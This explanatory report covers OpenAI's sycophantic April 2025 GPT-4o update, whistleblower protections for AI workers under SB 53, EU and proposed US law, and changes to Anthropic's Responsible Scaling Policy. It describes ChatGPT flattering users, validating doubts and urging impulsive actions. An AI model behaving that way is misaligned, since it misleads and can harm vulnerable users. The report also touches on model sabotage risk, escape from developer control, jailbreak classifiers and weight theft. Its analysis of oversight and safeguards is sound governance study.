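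OpenAI launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. For example, ChatGPT replied to one user that the idea of opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

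It is hard to say how much harm the update did in those few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. The update can't have caused most of these cases, which occurred over a much longer period. OpenAI and some others also question how far chatbots cause such crises in people who might have become ill anyway. Withdrawing the update did not end the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

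### When a tester's unease should count for more than a score

OpenAI had good reasons to trust its measurements. A tester may dislike a change to the model's familiar tone, while a trial collects reactions from many more people and other staff can repeat it. If a tester's unease alone could stop a launch, decisions might depend on who argued most forcefully.

A good score should settle a worry only if it measures what people are worried about. OpenAI had used clicks both to train the model and to help judge it, so the trial wasn't an independent check, and flattery could raise the score in both places. The other measure, how often people returned, was also ambiguous. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or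 unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more, but either way, frequent use was weak evidence that the product was good for them.

Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average results.

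The developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks. That is easy to conclude after a launch has gone wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and such cases rarely make the news. In 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued for learning from real use: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him to criticise this approach, but he is right that some faults appear only when millions of people use a product.

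A made-up example shows how false alarms could block or delay good updates. Suppose that 5 out of 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 alarms, or 17%, are right. A company that cancelled every update they disliked would lose 19 good ones to avoid 4 bad ones. If it instead delayed each of the 23 for a week to investigate, and the investigation always found the fault, the delays would add up to just under six weeks for each bad update it caught. A targeted test that took two days would reduce that to about 12 days.

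Good user ratings do not necessarily make a tester's warning less credible. Suppose that 90% of faulty updates do well in user trials, because users like flattery, compared with 60% of sound ones. Then 24% of the updates that worry testers but please users have a real fault, up from 17% of all updates that worry testers.

The objection about false alarms is a good argument against giving every tester a veto, but not against a short delay. If no existing test covers a tester's worry, the company should wait long enough to build one, and longer when the possible harm is severe or irreversible. If a well-designed test then finds no problem, the company can reasonably launch even if some unease remains. In April 2025 a delay would have done users little harm, since they already had a working version of GPT-4o.

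### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its account of the failure, OpenAI announced these changes:

- It would treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give expert testers' hands-on checks more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, and improve its automated tests, its A/B tests and its checks on whether models follow its guidelines.
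- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promises concerns sycophancy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was substantially less sycophantic. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These results don't show whether OpenAI gave testers' judgement more weight, because better automated tests could have produced the same improvement.

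Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Caution had hurt these people, some of whom felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight. Yet according to the article that Low reposted, Altman, under pressure from Google, told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI was again relying more on the kind of signal it had wrongly trusted in April, though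 this doesn't prove that it broke its promise.

That month executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. Fortune (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the model had been in development "for many months". The dispute may have been about quality rather than safety, so it is only weak evidence about the promises made in May. OpenAI did delay a model called Astra in August 2026 while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but only after the Hugging Face breach.

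## The right to warn: employees who speak up before a release

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it. An employee who is overruled in a case like this and still thinks the release is unsafe can take the matter further in several ways.

| Step | What it can change | What it can cost the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Object to managers | The tests, the safeguards or the launch date | Goodwill, and perhaps a promotion |
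| Go to the board | The chief executive's decision, if the board has the power to reverse it | The trust of the managers they bypassed |
| Tell a regulator | Whether anyone outside investigates, though often only after the launch | The job, if the employer finds out and no law covers the report |
| Tell the public | How much pressure the company faces from customers, politicians and its own staff | The job, shares in the company, and possibly a lawsuit |
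| Resign | Little, unless the person is hard to replace or explains why they left | Salary, future shares and any influence inside the company |

OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week. Managers or directors can act on an objection in that time, but a regulator would barely have time to read it. An employee might also be able to warn the public in time, but would be risking their career on test results that colleagues were still checking. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made speaking out riskier even for people who had already left.

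### The exit terms at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company within days of GPT-4o's launch. Together they had led its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. IT Brew (2024) reported that Leike at first posted only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. He thought the company should do much more to prepare for its next models, including their security and monitoring. His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and he felt safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

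Leike criticized the company's direction but did not claim that GPT-4o itself was dangerous, and he resigned too late to affect its release. His resignation exposed a dispute that outsiders could not otherwise have seen, but few of his colleagues spoke publicly. Fortune (2024) attributed much of their silence to OpenAI's exit terms, which the news site Vox had just revealed.

Under those terms, departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my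 vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Further leaked documents showed the company had pressured departing staff over their equity, as Business Insider reported in *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. It also told them it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement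 Clauses* (2024).

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could still keep people quiet, as it evidently did with Hilton. The company backed down because of press coverage. The law gave Kokotajlo little protection, so a company that attracted less attention might have left its terms in place.

The dispute had some lasting effects. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety. OpenAI told the institute that it now has such clauses only where the company and the employee each agree not to disparage the other. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say in public, but not what they tell the company or a regulator.

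### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 others published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory still employed by an AI company who gave his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

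The signatories argued that companies know a lot about the dangers of their models and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective regulation, employees are among the few people who can hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements often allow them to raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this problem because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

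They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- The company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
- It would set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets.
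- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, The Decoder reported. Employees could take concerns to either, but Altman was a member of the committee, and neither was the independent outside channel the letter had requested.

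The last request is the most controversial because it would sometimes let employees publish secrets. Proof that a model can help make a weapon may include some of the instructions, which can't be taken back once published. An employee may also see only part of the evidence. For example, a tester working with a version that never refuses could raise the alarm about an answer that the finished product would block. Managers who expect leaks may also share less with their safety staff.

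The risk of a mistaken warning grows with the number of employees who could issue one, for the same reason that the unilateralist's curse affects releases. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing a mistaken warning, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. A mistaken warning is less serious than a mistaken release of weights because the company can rebut it, but any secret it leaks is as permanent as the release of weights.

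The signatories partly accepted this, agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an anonymous process if an adequate one exists. Warning an outsider in confidence avoids most of the risk of leaks and gives someone else a chance to spot mistakes, but it works only if the outsider has the expertise and power to respond. In 2024, American employees had no obvious place to send a warning about a lawful but dangerous model.

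### What California now protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly covers what AI developers must publish and report, but it also added whistleblower protections to the state's labour code. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two levels of protection.

Any employee can report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. A large developer breaches SB 53 if it makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so a firm promise gives employees more to report than a vague one. If a company changes "would" to "may", as xAI did in 2025, it may also narrow what its staff can report.

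A smaller group can also report dangers that break no law. It consists of employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", whom SB 53 calls covered employees. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

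- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees can report a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal process. The company must send a monthly update to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI knew to be large enough for this duty to apply. A monthly update would come too late for a model the company tests in a week.

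LawAI found several gaps in the law. It doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors for red teaming. Early drafts had included contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It is also unclear which employees are covered. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks. The law also doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press, even in an emergency.

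SB 53 does more to protect employees who give a warning than to ensure that anyone acts on it. If an employee reports a danger but the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. The law also does not require developers to report such a danger themselves, which leaves the decision to their staff. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that this puts a heavy moral responsibility on employees.

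### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, former staff and people who help a whistleblower. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in a place like San Francisco, where both partners often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press after reports to the company and the authorities have not led to action, or when the public faces an immediate or obvious threat.

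Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive does not cover every danger, but its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. Courts will have to decide how broadly to apply that definition, and the protection is of little use to workers in California. The EU's voluntary code of practice also suggests that companies remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for example by publishing it.

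In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, including Brian Schatz, who had questioned OpenAI about its tests of GPT-4o, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

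Twenty-two groups have backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it, according to Senator Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

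Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a separate draft bill in the House that also includes whistleblower protections. The bill would override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protections but lose some of those they have under SB 53.

### An engineer whose company has broken no law

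Suppose Maya works for a large developer in California and tests the biology model described earlier for risks. Her results suggest that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company has followed its framework and described her results accurately, and the chief executive has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Maya thinks this is a terrible mistake, but she can't point to any law the company has broken.

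Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code covers her because assessing this risk is her job, a biological weapon is on the law's list, and an attack could easily injure more than 50 people. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she does not have to be right. She can tell the Attorney General, and the law bars her employer from punishing her for it.

If the company fires her a month later for poor performance, she can sue. She first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her a good deal because the company holds most of the records. A judge can also block the dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether firing her would scare her colleagues out of speaking up. The state's fine for retaliation is at most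 $10,000, so a large company has more to fear from her lawsuit.

Small changes to the facts can remove this protection or extend it to others:

| What changes | Does California law protect her? |
|---|---|
| Maya designs the app and saw the results by chance | Probably not, because assessing such risks isn't her job |
| She is a contractor hired to attack the model | No, unless a court decides that she is really an employee |
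| She tells a newspaper | Not explicitly |
| The model feeds users' delusions and could contribute to hundreds of separate deaths | Not as a catastrophic risk, because there is no single incident and the harm is not on the list |
| Criminals could direct the model to carry out a huge cyberattack | Not as a catastrophic risk, because people would be directing the attack |
| The company's public report misstates her results | Yes, if she reasonably believes it is materially misleading and tells the authorities, whatever her job |

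The federal bill would fill several of these gaps. It would cover the contractor and the app designer. Legal 500 cites chatbots that feed delusions as an example of the harm that makes such a law important. But Maya would still need to show that her company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and the chief executive would say it had responded by testing the model and adding safeguards.

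### Company policies and their use

A company can offer its staff more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute examined nine developers using evidence available up to early June 2026, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy on raising concerns. It scored each company on 29 criteria, such as protection from retaliation and the independence of investigators.

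| Developer | Published policy | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google publishes its code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct refers to one | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, but its code of ethics mentions rules | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No, though the company says it has one | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 |
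| Z.ai | No | 0.0 |

The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad policy. Still, it is hard to hold a company to a policy that outsiders can't read. The three highest-scoring companies had different strengths. Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators and anonymous employees write to each other, and OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days. Google did best on protecting people who go to the press as a last resort, for which Anthropic scored zero.

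All nine scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends, so there is very little evidence on how often employees use these channels or whether their reports ever change a release. California's Attorney General will publish the first anonymised summary of reports under SB 53 in 2027. The institute's list of known cases includes no one who used a formal channel to challenge a model's release, but a successful anonymous report might never become public.

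In one dispute that became public, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the firing came within weeks of her objection, and she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The rules on catastrophic risk would probably not have helped her, because an erotica feature does not pose the kind of risk they cover.

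An engineer at Google DeepMind has claimed at a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

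The clearest recent use of an official channel also involved Meta, though it concerned child safety rather than a new AI model. Six employees gave information to Congress for a Senate hearing in September 2025, two by testifying publicly and four anonymously. In July 2026, Senator Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had since fired two of the anonymous employees, who were said to have had excellent performance reviews, according to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). If the allegation is true, reporting confidentially to Congress did not protect their jobs.

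## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's scaling policy: rules written in advance, then rewritten

An employee can report a broken safety promise only if the company made a firm one. Anthropic made several in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. It promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the policy's stricter safeguards. Nine months later it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

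### The policy in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, shortly before the launch. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model needed at least ASL-2, which included defences against opportunistic thieves and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the weights. That security did not have to stop a state specifically targeting Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet worked out most of what ASL-4 would involve.

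Four capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic then needs |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 |
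| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Only the AI R&D-5 threshold had a formula. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms made it go 2.8 times further each year, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them.

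Anthropic had to run a full round of tests when a model was much more capable than the last one fully tested, or when six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Testers had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted fewer safeguards. If testing left a one-in-five chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, a company that waits for proof of danger would not add safeguards, but Anthropic's rule would require them.

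The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before a release, they had to send that decision, with the evidence and any internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. The policy gave neither body a veto over the release. A board can usually replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one model. The board did have to approve changes to the policy, so rewriting a rule formally required more approval than deciding that a model had satisfied it.

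The Responsible Scaling Officer also received anonymous reports of breaches from staff, so an employee who thought a release broke the rules would normally complain to one of the two people who had approved it. Anthropic promised to protect employees from retaliation for making reports, and they could report the officer's own conduct to the board. In 2026 Anthropic added another recipient for reports, an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a way to ask informally whether something counts as a breach.

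### Why Opus 4 got the third level

Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic had ruled this out for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had warned that a model in the near future might need more protection, and had begun to prepare. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, under ASL-2.

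Anthropic called the decision proactive, because the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard without being sure that a model needed it. The decision was less voluntary than this sounds, because the policy required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below the threshold.

The biological evidence was hard to interpret. The policy considered attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, and compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so testers rely on substitutes. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, TIME reported that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

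By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, since a person needs more than knowledge to make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

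The new safeguards were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and that block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker repeatedly extract long chains of useful instructions, and not to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and planned to train new classifiers on whatever they found. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, mostly from people who study biology for good reasons.

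Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorise access to them. Another limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second but would need almost 12 days at one megabyte a second, giving security staff much longer to notice.

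Anthropic had also just made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, from the threats the standard had to cover. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people trying to build weapons were more likely to get an unguarded model by jailbreaking one than by stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic will have trouble convincing outsiders that this reasoning came before the decision, because it relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it.

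Even so, the rule led Anthropic to build expensive safeguards against a danger it could not prove, and to have them ready for the launch. Anthropic later wrote that it had done so at a reasonable cost. The Opus 4 decision is therefore good evidence that a company will follow a rule it can afford, but not that it will follow one that requires it to give up a launch.

### Judgement inside the rule

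Other parts of the policy, besides the word "significantly", also left room for judgement. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to set a specific threshold for weapons, and kept a confidential list of the abilities that worried it. It set no pass mark, such as a number of hours without a successful jailbreak, for tests that attacked its own safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decided what any unintentionally ambiguous text meant.

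The burden of proof has the same difficulty, because the policy contained no figure for how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out. If one executive sets the threshold at 5% and another at 30%, they will disagree about the model with a 20% chance of helping a novice, even though both are following the policy.

Judgement mattered even more for AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As with Opus 4, Anthropic responded to the doubt by doing most of what the next step required. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the written case the policy would have required if the model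 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's later system cards also used surveys of its own staff as evidence of how well its models could do AI research. Staff are well placed to judge this because they know what a junior researcher does and have used the models on real projects that last longer than most tests. A model can do well on short tasks and still do poorly at research because it loses track of a project or misunderstands the purpose of an experiment.

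However, such surveys are weak evidence of safety. Small samples easily miss a minority view. Suppose 20% of a company's researchers think a model can already replace a junior colleague, and the company asks ten of them at random. The chance that all ten say no is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The people asked may also own shares in the company, and they can probably guess that a yes would mean more work and perhaps a delay. If managers ask the people who said yes to explain, they may clear up a misunderstanding, but they may also apply pressure unless they question those who said no just as closely.

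It is also unclear how to count the answers. If one researcher in ten says the model can do the job, a majority vote would leave the model below the threshold. But the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and a yes from someone who uses the model every day is a reason to doubt that. The company could make such a survey more convincing by letting an outside body run it, keeping the answers anonymous and deciding in advance how many yes answers would put the model over the threshold.

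### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Anthropic has always called the policy a living document, and it published a record of its changes. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not fully complied with the first version. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to put frequency ahead of quality.

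| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Staff had too little time to improve the tests | Looser |
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers ASL-3 | At the level first described, this ability would not need ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Such models could cause rapid, unpredictable advances | Stricter |
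| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Looser |
| February 2026 | Promises to delay depend on competitors | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser |
| February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months | More openness about how it makes decisions | Stricter |
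| April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Part of wider changes to oversight | Stricter |

Apart from the new thresholds, Anthropic mostly tightened its duties to explain itself and loosened its duties to stop.

In March 2025, Anthropic made a little-noticed but important change to its policy. It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Under that promise, it would have had to settle how to test for ASL-4 by the time it built Opus 4. It replaced this with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It did describe two higher thresholds, but left most of the ASL-4 safeguards for later. The timing matters because a company that waits to define a level does so when it already has a finished model and a launch date that the definition could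 delay.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By May 2025, that commitment already had an exception. If a rival passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

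Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
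- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A large gap separates these two situations. Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close. The other promise lapses if even one rival falls short of the standard. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

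Version 3.0 is stricter in some respects. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to dangers that rivals already create, the board and the Trust must now approve the risk report. Under version 2.2, they only had to receive the decision and the evidence behind it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) explained why it rewrote the policy. It had hoped that if its models crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would be persuaded to act. But the models entered a "zone of ambiguity" where Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that they had crossed one, so it had only a weak case for persuading others. Governments had also moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.

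Anthropic also doubted that any one company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND considered its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

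Anthropic argued mainly that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and people who favour faster release can add that a pause also delays useful products. It would be stronger if this situation had already occurred, but Anthropic wrote that it had not. The exception in version 2.2 already covered the situation, provided that a real rival was passing a threshold or about to. Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026, before the situation arose. In its defence, a company that rewrites a rule early and openly behaves better than one that waits for a crisis and quietly breaks it.

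Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is. He said version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of Mythos. Thezvi, who often criticises the company, agreed that it had sacrificed a great deal through these decisions.

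Amodei's list is good evidence of the restraint Anthropic's present leaders will show voluntarily, but it doesn't answer Calvin's complaint that they aren't required to show it, because leaders can change their minds or leave. Amodei (2026) himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, which became important again with the delays of November 2026.

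### The threshold of November 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research to clarify that it meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. Anthropic changed the wording again in July. It explained that if normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9²) in the same time.

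In August, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. METR, which reviewed the report with access to private data, agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not fully check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions on the risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

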